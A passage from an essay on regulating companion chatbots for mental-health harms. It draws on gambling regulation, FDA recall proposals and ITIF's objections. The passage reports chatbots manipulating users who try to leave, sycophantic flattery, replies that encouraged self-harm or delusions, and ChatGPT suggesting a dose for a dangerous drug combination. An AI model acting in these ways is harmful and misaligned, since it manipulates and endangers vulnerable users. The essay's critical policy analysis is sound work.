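A 1.1% levy on a chatbot company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would raise $110 million, about twice what it would cost to pay 470,000 participants in a safeguard trial. Much of a company's revenue may come from businesses that use its models to write software, so a fairer levy might cover only consumer products and charge companion apps more.

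Independent funding matters partly because companies currently measure the harms of their own chatbots. Even the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The gambling rule on contacting customers suggests how a regulator could use an independent survey. If the survey found that 1% of users were dependent and a company using the same definition had identified only 0.15%, the regulator could ask why the company had missed the rest.

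### Reminders, notices and time limits

A break reminder interrupts a long session with a suggestion to stop. OpenAI added such reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, and California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to show them to users known to be minors at least every three hours. No one appears to have published a test of whether the reminders improve users' sleep or mood.

Gambling research suggests that pop-up messages to chatbot users could have only a small effect. The Gambling Commission cites a study by Auer and Griffiths (2015) of online slot players who saw a pop-up after 1,000 games in a row. A simple message led 0.67% of them to stop. A fuller message, which also compared their play with other people's and corrected common false beliefs about gambling, led 1.39% to stop. A chatbot company could try a similarly specific message, such as telling users that they have chatted past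 2 a.m. on four nights this week.

A session timer also misses people who use a chatbot often but briefly. Someone who opens one 40 times a day for five minutes spends more than three hours on it without seeing a three-hour reminder. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of young adults, suggests that frequency of use and changes in use may be better signs of dependence than session length. A company could base reminders on these measures instead.

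New York requires a different message, which tells users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, according to The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026). The theory is that remembering this will make people less attached, but participants in the research Oduro describes generally already knew they weren't talking to a human.

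The notice could even do harm. In the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that it may make an isolated person feel more alone. It may also strengthen attachment, because many people confide in a chatbot because it can't judge them or gossip. In the worst case, they warn, a suicidal user may want to die in order to join the chatbot. Their article is an opinion paper, and these effects are untested. The notice also seems poorly suited to countering delusions, since someone who believes ChatGPT is a conscious machine already agrees that it isn't human.

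Oduro would replace one-time notices with regular reminders of chatbots' limitations and the signs of dependence, including during emotional conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder that the chatbot isn't human could be most distressing during those conversations. A company could test the wording and timing by varying them at random and asking users the next day how they felt.

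A session limit ends the conversation after a set time. Character.AI limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day in the weeks before it removed the feature for them. The closest evidence on whether such limits work comes from video games. Zendle and colleagues (2023) found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell after China restricted minors' playing time in 2019, though their data didn't separate minors from adults.

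A usage limit could cut someone off during a crisis or send them to another app. A shared self-exclusion scheme like GAMSTOP would make switching harder, but companies would have to verify users' identities. People could also still download a free model, much as excluded gamblers use foreign sites. Many people need a chatbot for work, so a practical scheme would let them block only companion chats, or all use at night.

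### Crisis referral and refusal

The California and New York laws require crisis referral as well as notices, and Oduro lists bills with similar provisions in Rhode Island, Illinois, Missouri, Pennsylvania and Washington. The published tests measure whether chatbots reply appropriately, but not whether users then call anyone or feel better. In Sophie Rottenberg's log, the chatbot advised her to seek professional help, but she hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist.

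A sudden referral can feel like a rejection, and users who dislike it may stop mentioning suicide. Oduro recommends "downshifts", in which the chatbot makes the conversation less intense while moving the user towards human help. Companies would also report false alarms, missed cases and how long it takes to reach a person. These figures would be more informative than California's yearly count of referrals. A trial could compare showing a helpline number with offering to place the call and continuing to chat until someone answers.

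Refusing to discuss a dangerous subject could push people towards worse sources, even if it seems safest. One legal argument for a middle course draws on three duties of American pharmacists, who can meet them all and still serve the patient. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy that knows a drug is dangerous for a particular patient must warn the patient or the doctor. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), Indiana's highest court held that pharmacists must stop refilling prescriptions for dangerous drugs when a patient uses them up unreasonably fast. In *Cottam v. CVS* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a pharmacy that chooses to provide information about a drug must do so completely.

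The case of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, shows how this might apply to a chatbot. In May 2025, he told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom, a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects, and asked whether Xanax would relieve his nausea. ChatGPT described the combination as dangerous but still suggested a dose. He died hours later with alcohol and both drugs in his system, and his parents are suing OpenAI. A blanket refusal might have led him to ask strangers on a forum. A chatbot that followed the pharmacists' rules would have refused to give a dose, but it would also have explained that his nausea might be a warning sign and told him how to reach poison control.

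No published study has measured where people go after a chatbot refuses to answer, or whether they come to more harm. The argument for harm reduction is also much weaker for suicide. Many drugs can be taken in safer ways, but there is no safe way to attempt suicide, and making lethal methods harder to obtain saves lives. A chatbot should therefore refuse to give information about methods but keep talking with the person about their distress.

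### Less relationship-seeking defaults

Most people keep a product's default settings, so a company could make its chatbot less intimate by default and let users choose more warmth. In the British dose-response trial, people became less attached to colder versions and found them about as helpful as warmer ones. Emotional health did not measurably differ after a month, so the main reason for a colder default is to prevent attachments that might cause trouble later.

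Some features are easier to give up. De Freitas cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. These tactics significantly increased engagement. They are the closest chatbot equivalent of a dirty needle, a source of harm that hardly any users want. The gambling equivalent is offering bonuses to customers who show strong signs of harm, which operators are not allowed to do.

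Oduro wants states to restrict designs that discourage people from leaving, and notes that laws on companion chatbots rarely restrict design for adults, apart from rules on suicide. Making chatbots less warm by default could backfire if the most attached users moved to a warmer, less careful competitor. The protests when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o suggest that some would.

### Parental controls and gradual withdrawal

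OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can block use at certain hours, switch off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. No trial of these controls appears to have measured teenagers' health. Parents who set them up were probably already paying more attention to their teenagers, so simply comparing families with and without the controls would be misleading.

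Teenagers can also open another account. An alert may get help to a suicidal child within hours, but it could also expose a child who has been complaining about an abusive parent. A teenager who knows about the alerts may stop confiding in the chatbot without turning to anyone else.

Gradual withdrawal is meant to reduce the distress of losing a companion. A company that plans to close a service or change a character could give notice, let users save their conversations and reduce daily use in steps, much as doctors taper some sedatives. Character.AI did roughly this when it lowered its time limits for minors over about four weeks. No law appears to require such a process.

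*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) found posts by people who were still distressed after they stopped using AI. These posts may not be typical, because people who felt fine after stopping had little reason to post. In a randomised trial, participants who gave up AI became less lonely. Tapering might prolong a harmful relationship or make users dread the end. A company closing a service could test whether longer notice helps by giving a random half of its users two weeks' notice and the other half eight.

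### Clinicians' digital safety plans

Clinicians can agree on limits with individual patients. Shah and Morrin's patient, the man who had taken psilocybin, had a hospital care plan that included the instruction "no ChatGPT", and his family restricted his access to his laptop. While he recovered, his doctors wanted to remove something that seemed to encourage his delusions, much as they might reduce noise.

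The restriction limited his right to receive information, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. Shah and Morrin considered it justified because he lacked the capacity to make decisions about chatbot use at the time, and because the restriction was temporary, targeted and under regular review. The restriction continued with his consent after he went home.

He recovered, but he had also stopped taking drugs, slept more and received treatment, so his case can't show whether the plan helped. Shah and Morrin suggest that clinicians explore such plans with patients during acute psychosis, and that services teach patients about safe AI use as part of relapse prevention.

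A "no ChatGPT" rule imposes temporary abstinence. For someone who is less ill, a harm reduction plan might allow a chatbot for work, rule it out after 11 p.m. and name a person to consult before acting on its medical advice. The plan should cover every chatbot, because the patient could otherwise switch to another. A total ban might prevent some patients from doing their jobs, or remove their only support at night.

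### Where the gambling analogy fails

Chatbots have much wider benefits than gambling. In the regulator's 2025 survey, the most common reasons people gave for gambling were the chance of winning big money (84%) and fun (69%). People use chatbots for work and study, and sometimes get effective emotional help from them. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people who had one session with a chatbot designed to help with breakups were less distressed a week later than people who only completed assessments. The comparison group had no conversation, so we can't conclude from the trial that a chatbot works better than talking to a friend. Still, a rule that reduces chatbot use could leave people without this kind of help.

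Regulators also can't measure the dose of a chatbot in money. Gambling operators know how much each customer deposits, and a loss of £1,000 is worse than a loss of £10. A flat-rate chatbot subscription costs the same for ten minutes a month as for ten hours a day. Hours are a poor substitute because they don't show what the user was doing. The young users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) described dependence by what they gave up, such as sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. A company can detect some signs of this, such as use at 3 a.m., but it can't tell whether a user has stopped seeing her friends.

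Flat fees change a chatbot company's incentives too. A gambling operator earns more from people who lose more, whereas a heavy chatbot user on a flat subscription mainly adds to computing costs. Chatbot companies may therefore resist limits on extreme use less than bookmakers do, though they still want users to be attached enough to keep paying.

Finally, chatbot harm often involves no single harmful act. Each spin of a slot machine is a separate event with a known stake, so the government can cap the stake at £5. Sam Nelson received one identifiably dangerous reply, but delusions and dependence usually build up over weeks of messages that may each seem harmless. Regulators could ban manipulative goodbyes, because anyone can recognise one on its own. To catch the slower harms, they would have to make chatbot companies monitor each person's behaviour for changes, as gambling operators do,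 and this would involve records far more intimate than a list of bets.

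## Approval, recall and the case against a health framework

When the FDA links a drug to a new danger, it can require a warning or take the drug off the market. If epidemiologists linked a chatbot update to a rise in psychosis, no American agency would have comparable power to order a recall. The company might fix the problem voluntarily, or a state might sue, but years of careful surveillance could also lead to no change. On paper, the EU's AI Act gives regulators more power, because it lets the European Commission ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

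Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, proposes an American recall power in *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes much of what Bernstein wants. ITIF accepts that recent child suicides create a clear need for some regulation, so the dispute is mainly over how far to restrict chatbots while the evidence is weak.

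### The Brookings proposal

Bernstein sorts the harms of companion chatbots into three layers. The first is a lack of guardrails, as when a chatbot encourages suicide or engages a child in sexual role-play. The second is design features that make people attached, such as flattery, a human voice and pleas not to leave. The third is the loss of social skills. Teenagers learn to cope with disagreement and embarrassment by experiencing them with other people, and a companion that always approves gives them no practice.

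Most laws deal only with guardrails. Bernstein wants to address all three layers by regulating companion chatbots in roughly the way governments regulate drugs and medical devices:

1. Regulators cover a product because of its effect on health, even if its maker never meant it for medical use.
2. Before launch, the company shows that the chatbot keeps within its guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships.
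3. After launch, the company reports harms and changes in use, such as a rise in hours per user.
4. If the product proves unsafe, the regulator can recall it until the company fixes it.

Part of the argument is economic. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to a rival that doesn't, which discourages any company from acting alone. A rule that applies to every company removes that disadvantage. Bernstein expects regulators to order few recalls. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, because manufacturers know that regulators could order them.

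The evidence for the three layers is uneven. There is direct evidence of replies that encouraged self-harm and of manipulative goodbyes, but the loss of social skills is mostly a prediction. Bernstein cites the research by OpenAI and MIT as finding that heavy use increases loneliness, but that research found only a correlation. Bernstein also notes that young Americans' time with friends in person fell from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024, but this decline began long before companion chatbots became popular. "AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All" is one of the articles cited for the claim that chatbots induce psychosis.

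### Intended use and the FDA

Under American law, a product is normally a medical device only if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that the agency can infer this intent from a product's design and distribution as well as from the maker's claims. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle isn't a device if it is unrelated to disease. The FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that teaches psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day".

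Suppose two companies sell the same chatbot, one as a treatment for depression and the other as a friend who is always available. The first company needs FDA authorisation and probably a clinical trial. The second may need neither, even if half its users are depressed. A company that sets out to help depressed people therefore faces more regulation than one that never checks how they are doing. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that people's everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the idea of intended use.

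By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market in September 2026 used generative AI in a regulated way.

The FDA has asked its advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression who refuse therapy. The advisers thought it could bring earlier treatment, especially to rural areas, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). But they wanted a clinician to assess each patient first, and they worried more about moderate and severe depression than about mild symptoms. For versions sold without a prescription, they wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators.

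In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the FDA would rate risk by how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong output could be. Companies couldn't avoid a high rating by choosing softer words, since the FDA thinks an output can direct a person's actions without using "recommend" or "should" (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026). The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

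The paper drew more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice (RAPS's *GenAI*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber also wants the FDA to leave alone any software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

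That definition would be an obstacle for Bernstein because the word "intended" is in the statute, so the FDA can't replace it with a test of impact. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether even the ideas in the discussion paper would need new legal authority. Bernstein doesn't say whether the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body should regulate companion chatbots, but Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law first.

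### Recalling software that updates remotely

Car makers carry out some recalls by sending a software fix to the car, and the regulator checks that they comply. A chatbot company could do the same without any action by its users. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 was in effect a voluntary recall, and it took only days. A formal recall could add duties to describe the defect, keep the withdrawn version for investigators to test, and get the regulator's agreement before restoring it.

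It would be harder to show that the fix works for a chatbot than for a car, because a chatbot's replies vary, while a new brake part behaves in much the same way in every car. To be 95% sure that a new version fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations of a certain kind, testers need about 3,000 such conversations without a failure. The conversations must also be long and realistic, since a model that passes a test of single messages can still do badly in them.

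A recall can also hurt people. Replika users were distressed when the company removed erotic role-play overnight, and a regulator that ordered a similar change would have to weigh such distress against the danger of waiting. A recall wouldn't reach copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

Approval before launch fits chatbots less well than recall does. Approval takes about seven years for a medical device, according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model after 15 months. The FDA does let device makers submit a plan for future changes, with limits and tests, and then make those changes without a new application. Such a plan could cover a revised safety filter but is unlikely to cover a completely new model.

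Bernstein argues that bills usually described as bans on companion chatbots for minors are recalls, because they remove an unsafe product until its maker redesigns it. Bernstein uses the new label partly to reduce resistance, since many people find bans paternalistic.

The comparison fits some bills better than others. New York's proposed S9051 would ban specific features in chatbots for minors, so a company could remove them and return to the market. The federal GUARD Act, which a Senate committee approved unanimously in April 2026, would bar minors from companion chatbots altogether. A car maker can resume sales after fixing faulty brakes, but under this act a company that proved its companion chatbot was good for lonely teenagers still couldn't offer it to them.

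### ITIF's objections

ITIF argues that "addiction" is not a scientifically accurate term for chatbot use. It also rejects comparisons with tobacco, because all cigarettes contain the same dangerous chemicals while chatbots differ, and because research hasn't shown that chatbots cause harm on a similar scale. The law professor Sara Gerke took the opposite view in a Brookings panel discussion, *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), and said that users' distress at losing access was like drug or alcohol addiction.

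ITIF has the better case for now, because there are no agreed criteria for chatbot dependence. But Bernstein's proposal doesn't depend on addiction, since a reply that encourages suicide is dangerous whether or not the user is addicted.

ITIF also expects warnings and time limits to do little. It compares warnings to the cookie banners that most people click through, and notes that children can get around a limit by opening a second account. Gambling and gaming research also suggests that these measures have little effect, though nobody has properly tested either one on chatbot users.

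Age checks burden adults because a company can't identify minors without checking everyone. ITIF cites a 99.3% success rate for one company's age-estimation software on 13- to 17-year-olds, but that figure doesn't measure how often the software mistakes adults for minors. If about 130 million American adults use chatbots and the software misjudges 5% of them, 6.5 million would have to prove their age some other way or accept a restricted service. ITIF would instead let parents mark a child's device once, and require age-restricted apps to check for the mark. This would spare adults but miss children whose parents never mark their devices, some of whom may be the least supervised.

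ITIF is less persuasive on sycophancy. It cites a study in *Science* finding that people prefer sycophantic models even when they give bad advice, and treats this as a reason not to restrict flattery. But the same finding supports Bernstein's claim that competition rewards unsafe design. ITIF's other point, that legislators would struggle to define sycophancy, is stronger, because people disagree about what counts as flattery and what is only politeness.

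### Free speech

In the United States, many restrictions on chatbots will face First Amendment challenges. ITIF argues that bans would cut off large amounts of speech for minors and adults who can't or won't prove their age. Bernstein replies that courts have so far declined to treat companion chatbots' output as protected speech, and that rules about a product's design are easier to defend than rules about its content.

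Little case law supports either side. Bernstein cites one chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal trial judge was "not prepared" to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle the case in January 2026. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about social media addiction, which suggests claims about harmful design can succeed. But a jury verdict doesn't bind other courts, and awarding damages for an injury is different from restricting a product in advance.

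Two Supreme Court decisions on other media give states mixed support for restricting minors' use of chatbots. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the research showed correlation, not causation. Most of the evidence on teenagers and chatbots has the same weakness. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the court upheld age checks for pornography websites. That ruling helps states that want to keep sexual role-play from minors, but it is much less useful for banning a chatbot that acts as a friend.

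Bernstein's proposal for approval before launch is probably the part most vulnerable to legal challenge. If a chatbot's output is speech, required approval would amount to a licence to publish, and American courts are extremely suspicious of such licences. Recalling one feature after evidence of harm would be easier to defend. Even then, a rule against constant notifications is safer than a rule against flattery, because a regulator can identify flattery only by judging what the chatbot said.

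Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, is a weaker defence for chatbot companies because their own software generates the replies.

### Medicalising ordinary use

A health framework could also turn ordinary behaviour into a medical problem. Novels, football and friends all affect people's mood and loneliness, so a test based only on health impact would cover far too much. Bernstein limits the test to chatbots that simulate companionship, but that again requires judging what a product is for. It is also hard to decide whether the test should cover ChatGPT, which features in most of the news stories about psychiatric crises, although most people use it for things other than companionship.

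People can grieve for a chatbot without being ill. ITIF points out that many people form one-sided attachments to celebrities and fictional characters, and that these can help teenagers explore who they are. If doctors and parents treat every such attachment as a symptom, some healthy users may come to think of themselves as sick. The FDA's advisers saw a related risk and wanted a clear distinction between wellness products and medical care, especially for children.

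This objection applies more to diagnosing users than to regulating products. Governments require seat belts without treating drivers as patients, and could similarly ban chatbots from manipulating users who say goodbye. Requiring companies to prove that a chatbot doesn't displace human relationships is more troubling, because a regulator would have to decide how much time alone is healthy.

### Who has to prove what

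Bernstein would make companies prove that their chatbots are safe, while ITIF wants strong evidence of harm before governments impose restrictions. As long as the evidence is weak, whichever side has the burden of proof will usually lose.

The burden on companies would be manageable for average effects. A trial with about 12,500 people, roughly the size of the French one, could rule out a fall in average well-being of more than 0.05 standard deviations. Paying participants $110 each would cost about $1.4 million, which is little for OpenAI but a lot for a start-up. Ruling out rare harms would require a far larger trial. Drug makers have the same problem, which is why regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them.

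Governments would struggle just as much to prove harm, because the companies hold most of the data on exposure. A rule that leaves chatbots alone until someone proves harm gives companies a reason not to look for it. Bernstein adds that waiting for proof also carries risk, since all users serve as the test group in the meantime. But delaying a useful product deprives people of its benefits.

A sensible compromise would make the burden of proof depend on what users stand to lose. Companies should have to justify features that hardly anyone wants, such as guilt-tripping people who try to leave, while governments should have to justify cutting adults off from a chatbot. If reports produce a credible signal of harm, the company should have to investigate and share its data.

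### Whether evidence from social media transfers

Bernstein relies heavily on the example of social media to argue that governments were wrong to leave information technology alone. The brief cites warnings from the US Surgeon General and the World Health Organization, but acknowledges that scientists still dispute the evidence. Even if social media harms teenagers, some of the likely causes, such as bullying and comparison with other people's lives, hardly apply to a private conversation with a chatbot. Others, such as lost sleep and less time with friends, could apply to chatbots too.

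ITIF is inconsistent about whether chatbots are comparable to social media. It objects to copying social media rules for chatbots because the two technologies are "vastly different", but it defends flattering chatbots by noting that many Facebook and Instagram users kept their personalised feeds when Meta offered a chronological one.

Chatbot trials are more relevant than either side's comparisons, but the main trials enrolled adults, and most of the proposed bans concern minors. Social media research is at least about teenagers, and it is a good reason to study sleep and friendships among young chatbot users, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much harm chatbots do.

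### Weighing common benefits against rare harms

ITIF's strongest argument may be that restrictions also harm people. It says shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and that chatbots are available at night, when friends and therapists may not be. Some teenagers use them to discuss sexuality or health because they don't feel safe raising these subjects at home.

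However, the availability of chatbots doesn't show that they help. Most young Americans who sought advice from a chatbot called it helpful, but most of the Essen patients who used one in a crisis and answered the clinic's question did not. Bernstein cites a study of students in which 3% said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. The students' reports deserve the same caution as reports of harm.

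A calculation with invented numbers shows why both sides can have a point. Health economists often measure gains and losses in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Suppose a companion app has a million users and the following effects in a year:

| Effect | People | QALYs each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly less lonely | 200,000 | +0.003 | +600 |
| Extra psychotic episode | 100 | −0.5 | −50 |
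| Extra suicide | 10 | −40 | −400 |
| Net effect | | | +150 |

The app does more good than harm by this measure, although it kills ten people. But each lonely user gains the equivalent of only about one extra day in full health. If that gain were half as large, the net effect would be −150. Researchers would struggle to tell these cases apart. If quality-of-life scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a trial would need about 140,000 people to detect a benefit of 0.003, 11 times as many as took part in the French trial.

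The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Many people would not accept ten deaths in exchange for making 200,000 others slightly less lonely, whatever the total.

Regulators can often avoid this question by changing the app instead of choosing between the current version and none. Suppose a safeguard prevents half of the extra suicides but makes the app a little less comforting, reducing its benefit by a tenth.

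| | Benefit as assumed | Benefit half as large |
|---|---|---|
| Current app | +150 QALYs | −150 QALYs |
| App with the safeguard | +290 QALYs | +20 QALYs |

The safeguard is worth having in both cases, so a regulator could require it without knowing whether the original app does more good than harm. A ban would be better than the original app only if the benefit were small, and it would be worse than the safeguarded app in both cases.

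### Measures both sides could accept

ITIF supports more public research on how companion chatbots affect children, and setting the safety standards Bernstein proposes would require that research. ITIF and Bernstein both want the law to distinguish companion chatbots from customer-service chatbots. ITIF also supports crisis protocols for suicidal users, which would deal with part of Bernstein's first layer.

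ITIF and Bernstein are closer on manipulative design than their rhetoric suggests. ITIF criticises companions that act sad when a child doesn't log in every day, but it would let parents switch such features off, while Bernstein would make companies remove them. A reasonable middle course would be to switch these features off by default for children and let parents allow them. There is much less room for compromise on age checks for all users and bans for all minors.

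Transparency is the most useful area of agreement. Bernstein wants companies to report harms and patterns of use. ITIF approves of the requirement in California's SB 243 that companies report crisis referrals to a health agency every year. Adding the number of users in each age group and the dates of major model changes to these reports would cost companies little and wouldn't expose anyone's conversations.
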